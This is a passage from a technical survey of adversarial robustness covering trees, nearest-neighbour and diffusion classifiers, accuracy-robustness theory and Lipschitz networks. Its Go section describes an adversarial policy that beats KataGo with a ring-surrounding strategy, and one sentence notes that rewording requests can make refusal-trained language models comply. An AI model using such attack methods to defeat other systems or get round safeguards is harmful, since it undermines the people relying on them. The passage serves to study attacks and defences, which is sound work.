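Ordinary decision-tree training chooses the split that best separates the classes in the training data. Chen and colleagues choose the split that does so best after an attacker has moved every example within ε of the threshold to the worse side. In their ten-point illustration, one split classifies eight points correctly but an attacker can make it fail on all ten, while another classifies seven correctly whatever the attacker does. For boosted trees, they approximate the worst case by trying four arrangements of the nearby examples: leaving them in place, moving them all left, moving them all right, or moving each to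 the opposite side.

MNIST suits this method because most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1, so they can change a lot without crossing a threshold near the middle. Ordinary training does not favor such a threshold over one of 0.05. The method helped less on the RNA data, where the smallest successful change grew only from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

Training on attacked examples had worked less well for trees. Kantchelian and colleagues added more than 11 million attacked examples over 1,000 rounds of boosting, each with at most 28 pixels changed by any amount. The ensemble withstood changes to a few pixels better than any other model they tested, but became easier to fool under the other three measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earliest trees, which were built before the later attacked examples were added, remained in the ensemble as weak points. *Robust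 Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes two successors to Chen and colleagues' method, TREANT and GROOT, which let users specify what an attacker can change.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier does hardly any learning beyond storing the training set. To classify a new input, it finds the k closest stored examples and takes a vote among their labels. Like a decision tree, it gives the same answer throughout each region and switches abruptly at the boundaries.

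A nearest neighbor classifier with k = 1 gives each input the label of its closest training example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) computes the smallest change to an image that would change its label. On MNIST, this minimum averaged 1.49 in L2 distance. Moving the image straight towards the nearest example with a different label took an average change of 1.85, because the shortest route to another class often goes in a different direction. Simple bounds reduce the number of separate calculations needed per image from about 54,000, one for each training example of another class, to 2.5 on average.

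Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, extend this idea to any classifier that divides the input space into flat-sided regions, including decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers with larger k. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the number of regions grows roughly as n^k for n training examples, so for larger k they check only regions that contain nearby training examples of other classes.

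On MNIST, this crude classifier was more robust to adversarial examples than a small convolutional network, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and no defence on either model.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-nearest neighbour | 96.6% | 72.9% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 98.9% | 18.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-nearest neighbour | 76.5% | 21.8% |
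| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 90.6% | 18.2% |

The nearest-neighbour figures are exact and therefore certified accuracies, while the network's are only upper bounds on its robust accuracy. The advantage nearly disappears on Fashion-MNIST, and on harder images such as CIFAR-10 nearest neighbour is too inaccurate to be worth comparing, as Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) prove that whether a larger vote helps depends on how k, the number of neighbors that vote, grows with the amount of data. If k is fixed and the label is uncertain near some input, so that similar inputs sometimes belong to different classes, then under mild conditions the distance from that input to an adversarial example shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

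Nearest-neighbour classifiers have this weakness because minority labels cluster by chance. If 10% of the examples in an area carry the minority label, the probability that three given neighbours all carry it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With enough data, even a tiny area around the input holds 5,000 separate groups of three, and the probability that at least one group has only minority labels is over 99%. An attacker only has to move the input to such a group. The problem is hard to see from accuracy. With k = 1 and 10% minority labels everywhere, the classifier would still be right 82% of the time, compared with a best possible 90%.

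If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of input dimensions, chance clusters can no longer decide the vote. The classifier then becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the likelier label. But for MNIST's 60,000 training images, this formula gives about 23,000 neighbours before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call values this large impractical, and they don't know whether k has to grow this fast.

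Measurements at ordinary values of k are inconclusive about whether using more neighbours makes the classifier more robust. For telling 8s from 0s, Wang, Liu and colleagues proved that the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer was on average between 2.27 and 2.49 for k = 1, and between 2.18 and 3.79 for k = 9. The classifier could therefore be considerably more robust with nine neighbours than with one, or slightly less robust.

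Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri removed training examples that lay close to examples of the other class, unless they were confident of the label, instead of letting more neighbours vote. This helped on two of their three datasets. On MNIST, where the data are sparse for the number of dimensions, it slightly lowered accuracy under small attacks and raised it under large ones. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020), Yang and colleagues object that this method aims for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which may itself lack robustness. They aim for the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy, and delete the fewest examples needed to leave any two with different labels at least 2r apart, where r is the size of the perturbation to withstand.

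These chance clusters resemble the mislabelled squares in Nakkiran's experiment, where a ResNet18 became fragile by fitting wrong labels. In both cases, the fragility can arise without a small input change growing from layer to layer.

### Classifiers that model the images

A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, then picks the class under which a new image is most probable. This might make it harder to fool, because a picture of a dog with a faint pattern that happens to predict "cat" is still improbable as a picture of a cat. The idea worked on MNIST, but Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (*Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, 2021) found that their generative models of CIFAR-10 were still prone to adversarial examples despite high accuracy on unaltered images.

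Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, later did better. To classify an image with one, you add noise to the image, have the model predict that noise once for each class, assuming the image belongs to it, and choose the class with the smallest error. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) described a method that first adjusts the image to make it more probable and then classifies it this way. The paper reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adaptive attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

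That is far above the 54.9% that Hill and colleagues' chaotic defence reached, though here too the inventors evaluated their own defence. A diffusion model is itself a deep network, so the result, if it holds, supports the view that vulnerability depends on what a model learns.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs such as KataGo combine a neural network with a search through possible moves, and play far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

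The opponent doesn't play Go well. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the stones until it is too late to save them. The strategy also worked against other strong programs, and human experts learnt to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three ways of hardening the programs, and trained a new opponent against each:

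| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions constructed to contain the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive opponents | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

As with image classifiers, defences that stopped some known attacks failed against new ones, most of which were variations on the ring.

In other ways, the attack is unlike an adversarial photograph. The opponent steers the game over many moves into positions that KataGo rarely encounters, rather than making a tiny change to a normal position. The attack also doesn't look chaotic. People can learn the plan and repeat it against several programs, so it exploits a stable error. In a chaotic system, the slightest variation in play would soon spoil the plan.

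### Language models

Language models can be sensitive to changes not intended as attacks. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied the punctuation, spacing and capitalisation of prompts while keeping their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats on the same task.

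That is the largest gap they found, and it comes from a 2023 model. It is a difference in average accuracy over a whole task, so a bad format causes errors on many questions. People can also reword requests so that a model trained to refuse them complies, but the rewording needn't be small or harmless.

Text generation is closer to a dynamical system than image classification is, because the model applies one rule repeatedly, adding a word at each step and taking its own output as input. If a small change in the prompt alters one word, everything after it may differ. The amount of wording that changes is still a poor measure of sensitivity, because two proofs with hardly any sentences in common can reach the same conclusion, and adding the word "not" can reverse an answer. The definition of a Lyapunov exponent also requires arbitrarily small changes, but a prompt can only change by whole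 symbols. Researchers can make arbitrarily small changes to the model's internal values instead, but an attacker who only types prompts can't.

### People and monkeys

If adversarial examples came only from quirks of artificial networks, perturbations made for networks should not affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using perturbations that fooled several convolutional networks at once. They showed people each image for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that cut processing short, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

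People made more mistakes on the attacked images. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but should have destroyed its meaning. The flipped perturbations caused fewer errors, so lower image quality doesn't fully explain the mistakes. The perturbations were allowed to be large, though. They could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

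Adversarial changes can influence people's judgements without a time limit on viewing. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of a photograph, altered towards different classes, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither contained one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

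This supports Ilyas and colleagues' claim that some perturbations carry real information about a class. It doesn't mean that people fail as networks do. An undefended network may label a vase "cat" with near certainty, while a person still sees a vase and leans slightly one way when forced to choose. The experiments used perturbations made for networks, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so they give only a lower bound on how far a perturbation designed for a particular person could mislead them.

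Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to a direct attack in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They designed perturbations to change the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps to recognise objects. The neurons were about as sensitive as the units of adversarially trained networks. This doesn't show that the monkeys would misidentify the objects, because later stages may average over many neurons or be insensitive to the directions that the attack disturbed, just as an output layer can be insensitive to some changes in the layer before it.

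Brains also exhibit actual chaos, but it isn't obviously connected to these effects. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments on how the retina responds to flashes of light. At low rates, every flash produced the same response. Above 9 flashes per second the response repeated every second flash, above 12 it repeated every fourth, and above 15 it was chaotic. People simply reported that the light flickered. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smells fires chaotically at rest but switches to a regular rhythm when the animal recognises a smell it has learnt.

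### A common weakness, but not a common mechanism

These cases share a gap between average and worst-case performance. Training and ordinary tests reward a system for handling typical inputs, but a deliberate search finds unusual ones that it handles badly. The search can use gradients, an optimisation program, a list of nearby training examples or thousands of games of Go.

The word "adversarial" covers very different failures. In decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, a small change moves the input across a decision boundary, where the answer jumps although the Jacobian is zero on both sides. Go programs misjudge a certain kind of position, which the attacker needs many moves to reach. People are the hardest to fool, although the brain is the only one of these systems with well-documented chaos. When shown adversarial images, they mostly keep the right answer and their preferences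 shift a little.

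## Must a robust classifier be less accurate in principle?

Training an image classifier to resist adversarial examples usually lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) saw that accuracy fall from 92.2% to 79.6% on CIFAR-10 when they trained against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The drop may come from poor training methods, or from a conflict between accuracy and robustness that no classifier could avoid. Researchers have proved that such a conflict exists in some artificial tasks. Nobody has proved that it exists for photographs, but the best-known argument that it doesn't also has a gap.

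### A task where the goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task with two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent and normally distributed, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak features to exceed the 95% accuracy of x₁.

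An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives them the same distribution as weak features from the other class. The attacker can't change the sign of x₁, because that would take a perturbation of at least 1.

To see how much damage this does, let u be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs where x₁ is right, and v its error rate where x₁ is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. Its clean error is

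δ = pu + (1 − p)v.

After the attack, an input whose x₁ is right looks like an unaltered member of the other class whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier mislabels such members with probability v, and here that mistake happens to be the correct answer. Likewise, an attacked input whose x₁ is wrong gets the correct answer with probability u. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

pv + (1 − p)u.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pv + p²u/(1 − p). This is at least as large as the expression above, because p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p whenever p is at least 1/2. So a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, that is 19δ:

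| Clean accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only x₁ achieves the result in the last row. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for slightly larger η, a linear SVM trained in the ordinary way has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes the SVM ignore the weak features.

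The bound holds for every classifier, even with unlimited data. But it assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, that the weak features overlap between classes, and that the budget is at least 2η, the gap between the class averages.

Some evidence suggests that real images have a similar structure. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. When they used only the most informative pixels, ordinary training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. But when they trained a network on very few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict at every training set size.

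### Splitting the robust error

An attacked input can count as an error because the classifier already got it wrong, or because the classifier got it right but the decision boundary was within reach. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its boundary. If a model gets 10% of inputs wrong and another 35% are right but too close, its robust error is 45%.

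This equation holds for any classifier, including one for which all three terms are zero, so it doesn't imply that lowering one kind of error must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues' own illustration shows two boundaries that both separate the training points perfectly, one of which lies farther from the points.

They do give an example where accuracy and robustness conflict. Divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures. The conflict depends on the width of the stripes. If they were 100ε wide, the perfect classifier's robust error would be about 2%, and with empty gaps of more than 2ε between the stripes, it would be zero.

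Zhang and colleagues used the split to design TRADES, a training method with one loss term for each kind of error and a setting that balances them. Changing the setting shows how much accuracy this particular method loses as robustness increases, but a better method might lose less.

### Are the classes in real images too close together?

If the classes in photographs were as close together as those stripes, a robust classifier would have to be less accurate. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. One of the datasets it measured was SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

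| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε if we leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. *OCCAM* (2024) found that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, are also typically well separated when compared by the features that trained networks extract.

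Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both robust and accurate if members of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns a new image to the class with the nearest possible member. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. An attack smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the distance to the cat class stays below r, the other distances stay above r, and the answer can't change. With CIFAR-10's measured gap, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on attack size.

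Building this classifier would require every possible picture of a cat. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is too inaccurate on CIFAR-10 to be useful. The theorem shows that a good classifier exists but doesn't give a way to learn it from examples.

The theorem also applies to all possible images, while the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but I think it matters more than they suggest. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one colour value, so their L-infinity distance is large whatever their classes.

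Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task would pass the same test. If we drew 60,000 inputs from it with the numbers used above, a rough calculation suggests that the closest two from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that task. Yang and colleagues correctly reply that its classes aren't separated, since a normal distribution has no limits and inputs from the two classes can come arbitrarily close. But measuring distances in a sample of realistic size wouldn't reveal this. So we can't tell from the measured gaps whether photographs are like Tsipras and colleagues' task or like the separated classes in the theorem.

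Ambiguous images cause a further problem, because their labels are uncertain and even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong. The share of all inputs it gets wrong for this reason is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that this uncertainty limits certified accuracy, since a classifier counts as robust at an image only if it is right about everything nearby. Yang and colleagues note that standard datasets mostly leave out ambiguous images, such as dogs that look like cats. Practical tasks may include more such images.

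Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence from training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and about 93% of them under a 10-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. So the network could be both accurate and apparently robust on its training images, and its main failure was in generalizing to new ones.

That failure is partly fixable. On SVHN, adding dropout (switching off random neurons during training) to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, the original network had not reached the best possible trade-off.

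### Robustness can take more examples

One reason for poor results on new images may be a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes that are round Gaussian clouds with opposite centres. For instance, each input might have 10,000 features, which average +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern for one class and the reverse pattern for the other. Each feature might also have noise with a standard deviation of 5.

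A linear classifier built from a single training example can classify new inputs with over 99.9% accuracy. Its weights are that example multiplied by its label. These weights are mostly noise, which largely cancels out on a new input but not under attack. Changing each feature by 0.25 can fool this classifier about half the time. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights enough that the same attack almost never works.

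Schmidt and colleagues prove the general version for L-infinity attacks, with noise of order d^(1/4) in d dimensions. One example is enough for a clean error of 1%. For budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a robust error of 1% needs a number of examples that grows as

ε²√d,

and no learning method can do much better. If the number is smaller by a factor of about log d, any method's robust error is close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

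So robustness takes more data, but with enough of it the same classifier is both accurate and robust. How much more depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every feature is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each feature to −1 or +1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, and then a single example is enough. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels are similar, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on colour photographs.

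### Fitting data smoothly takes more parameters

A model can usually fit n training examples with about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the dimension of the inputs. More exactly, if σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and the model's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by an amount g, then its Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm is at least of order

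(g/σ) · √(nd/N),

where N is the number of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The law has three conditions:

- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters aren't enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any function with gentle slopes is almost constant over most inputs. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed.
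- The labels contain random noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise level.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random and the model fits them perfectly. A function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over most inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly e^N distinct functions. For any of them to be likely to fit, N must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/N).

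For 60,000 inputs with 784 dimensions each, a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of order 28. Reducing it to order 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

This helps to explain why robust networks need more capacity, but it doesn't imply that a robust classifier must be less accurate. A model can predict new labels well without fitting the noise in old ones, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops at the noise level. Nakkiran's ResNet18, for example, was robust on the black and white squares until it began to fit the wrong labels. A high Lipschitz constant also needn't make a model vulnerable near real images.

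Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust models of the time. They call the estimate highly speculative, and it depends heavily on how many independent ways photographs can vary. They assume roughly 2,000, about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, but also cite a study's estimate of about 40. With their figure of 14 million images, using 40 would give only 560 million parameters, which robust models already had.

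Without isoperimetry, the guarantee is weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/N) for networks on any bounded data, without the original law's factor of √d. The original law measures fit by squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to training examples that aren't independent.

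### Good classifiers that training can't reach

Even with enough data and parameters, a robust classifier might be too hard to compute. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and co-authors in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is merely accurate. It is unclear how far such examples apply to photographs. Zhang and colleagues note that minimising classification errors is NP-hard in general even without an attacker, yet ordinary training still produces accurate image classifiers.

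Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that fixing a network's size before training can rule out stability. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers and neurons. For each such architecture, there are two-class problems and distributions of data where, given enough examples, all of the following are very likely:

1. Some network of that size labels all the training and validation data correctly.
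2. Every network of that size fails on at least q of those data points under a tiny perturbation, which changes no more than two input values and is the same for all q points.
3. A network of a different size labels all the data correctly and remains correct in a small region around each point.

Adversarial training can't help here, because it searches among networks of the chosen size and none of them is stable. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the network's size has to depend on the data.

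The theorem allows a network to have robust accuracy close to 100%, because the share of failures it guarantees shrinks as the dataset grows. To guarantee q failures, the number of examples must be at least a constant times (qM)^(3/2), where M is the product of the hidden layers' widths after adding 1 to each. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, M is 10,201. If the constant were 1, guaranteeing one failure would take about a million examples, and guaranteeing 100 would take about a billion.

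The theorem also allows the data points to be very close together. If the constant were again 1, then for 1,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and a 90% chance that the result holds, it would guarantee a separation of only 2 × 10^(−16). Yang and colleagues measured separations of 0.09 to 0.74 in image datasets. The theorem proves that fixed-size networks fail on some problems, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. Bastounis and colleagues say that a different methodology may cure the instability.

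They also prove that for some standard training problems, networks exist that come close to minimising the loss, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute them with probability greater than 1/2.

### When the budget changes the right answer

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. If one does, a classifier has to mislabel the perturbed input to count as robust.

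Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens on MNIST. They changed images of digits so that people would see a different digit, for example by moving an image towards the most similar image of another class. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people shown the image agreed on a new label.

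| L-infinity budget | Automated changes that altered people's answer | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automated examples at that budget and only 12% of those made by hand. The certificate was mathematically valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep labeling an image a 3 after it had become a 5. Among the models they tested, the more robust ones matched people's labels less often.

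A smaller budget avoids this mistake but doesn't cover larger changes that leave a person's label the same, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird recognisable. They prove that finding a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

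The same objection applies to Tsipras and colleagues' task. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that their attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. After the attack, the weak features point so strongly to the other class that, for a typical input with a correct x₁, the odds against the original label are about 3.5 million to one. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore reading the evidence correctly. Tsipras and colleagues can reply that the true label of a photograph is what a person sees in it, and people ignore many of the faint patterns that networks use. Their task is then a fair model of photographs only if those patterns correlate with the class without being part of what defines it.

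Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, find a subtler version of the problem in the loss that adversarial training uses. Suppose one image has a 60% probability of being a cat, and another image within the budget has an 80% probability. A model that outputs these numbers is perfectly accurate. But the usual robust error compares the model's output for the second image with the true probability for the first, so it counts the correct 80% as an error. Training then favours a model that is too smooth. Their alternative, SCORE, compares the model's output for each altered image with the true probability for that same image, so a perfectly accurate model has no error.

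They also prove how far the two definitions can differ. Let R be the usual robust error, S the SCORE error, and C the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. If all three use the same proper distance between probabilities, then

|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C.

When the true probabilities don't change within the budget, C is zero and the two errors are equal, so the usual definition creates no conflict. Nobody can calculate C exactly for photographs, but in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations of 2 brightness levels slightly shifted people's choices, which suggests that C isn't quite zero. At 8/255, people still recognise nearly all CIFAR-10 images as before, so a badly chosen budget probably explains little of the accuracy that robust classifiers lose there. It explains a great deal of the loss on MNIST at 0.4.

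## Can a network be built so that small changes stay small?

A designer can cap how much each layer stretches the difference between two inputs. If the cap is 1, no change to the input can produce a larger change in the scores. Such networks have been built, with proofs that no perturbation of a given size changes how they classify particular images. They are slightly less accurate than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and much less accurate on ImageNet.

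### Capping the stretch of each layer

A network is 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if the change in its scores is never larger than the change in its input, with both measured in that norm. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so the network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer's constant is at most 1. ReLU meets this condition because its slope never exceeds 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix.

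The simplest method is to divide each matrix by its largest singular value, but this can shrink useful differences. Suppose each matrix stretches some direction half as much as the direction it stretches most. After the division, a difference along that direction halves at every layer, and about a thousandth of it remains after ten layers. If that difference distinguishes cats from dogs, the network will give them nearly the same scores. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve every length.

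Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain such matrices:

- Training adds a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when the matrix W is orthogonal. This usually brings W close to orthogonal without quite getting there, so the constant isn't exactly 1.
- Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In a layer with two numbers, W is a rotation by an angle that training can choose freely.
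- Training starts with orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

These constraints needn't rule out a good classifier. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, though whether this holds for several outputs is an open question. Standard attention is harder to constrain because it multiplies the input by itself, so its slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

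The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent of a 1-Lipschitz network, measured from input to scores, can't be positive at any input, so the network is nowhere chaotic by that measure.

### Turning a margin into a guarantee

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a margin of m, no perturbation with an L2 length below m/√2 can change its answer. The proof is short:

1. Let the perturbation have length r, and let Δ be the resulting change in the list of scores. Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, Δ is no longer than r.
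2. The winner's lead over any other class j changes by Δ_winner − Δ_j. This is the product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in the winner's place, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere.
3. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2·r.
4. Every lead is at least m to begin with, so all of them stay positive as long as r is less than m/√2.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 1.3, "dog" 0.8 and every other class less than 0.8. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. In the worst case, the perturbation lowers "cat" by 0.25 and raises "dog" by 0.25, which is a score change of length 0.5/√2.

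For a network with Lipschitz constant L and margin m, the certified radius is m/(L√2). Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies m and L by ten, so the radius doesn't change, and setting L to 1 is only a convention. For the same reason, a large margin alone doesn't show that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

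The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a program formally proved correct for exact arithmetic issued false certificates. An adversary who controls the network's weights can produce such failures on ordinary test images at standard budgets. To prevent them, Murray proposes bounding the rounding error separately and allowing for it in the certificate. Certificates can also be false because L is underestimated. The usual method of computing a largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above.

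### Folding without stretching

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive a 1-Lipschitz layer from the theory of dynamical systems. They treat each block of a residual network as a small step in following a differential equation, so they start with the equation

dx/dt = F_t(x)

and ask when two solutions x and z can't move apart. The squared distance between them changes at the rate

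2(x − z)ᵀ(F_t(x) − F_t(z)).

The distance between two solutions of dx/dt = F_t(x) never grows, wherever they start, if F_t(x) = −∇f_t(x) + A_t x, where f_t is a convex function, shaped like a bowl, and A_t is a matrix with A_tᵀ = −A_t. The first term moves both solutions down the slope of the bowl, which never drives them apart. The second term only rotates the difference between them, which leaves its length unchanged.

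A real network takes finite steps, and a step that is too long could overshoot the bottom of the bowl and separate the points. Meunier and colleagues work out the longest safe step and arrive at the convex potential layer,

z = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ σ(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Take a single number, with W = 1 and b = 0. The layer leaves negative numbers alone and turns a positive x into −x. The inputs 0.5 and 1 become −0.5 and −1, still 0.5 apart, while −1 and 0.5 become −1 and −0.5, which brings them closer. The doubling map stretches every gap and then wraps the result back into a bounded range. This layer folds its input without stretching it.

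Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 such layers without normalisation. If each layer had instead enlarged differences by 1%, they would have grown about 21,000-fold over 1,000 layers.

Not every layer has to stay within the cap. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) allows one layer to expand differences if another contracts them enough to compensate. For instance, contraction at a rate of 0.25 for two units of time cancels expansion at a rate of 1 for half a unit.

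### Networks that flow or settle

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, uses a differential equation as its hidden layers. The image is the starting state x(0), a numerical solver computes the state x(T) at a fixed time T, and a final linear layer turns x(T) into scores.

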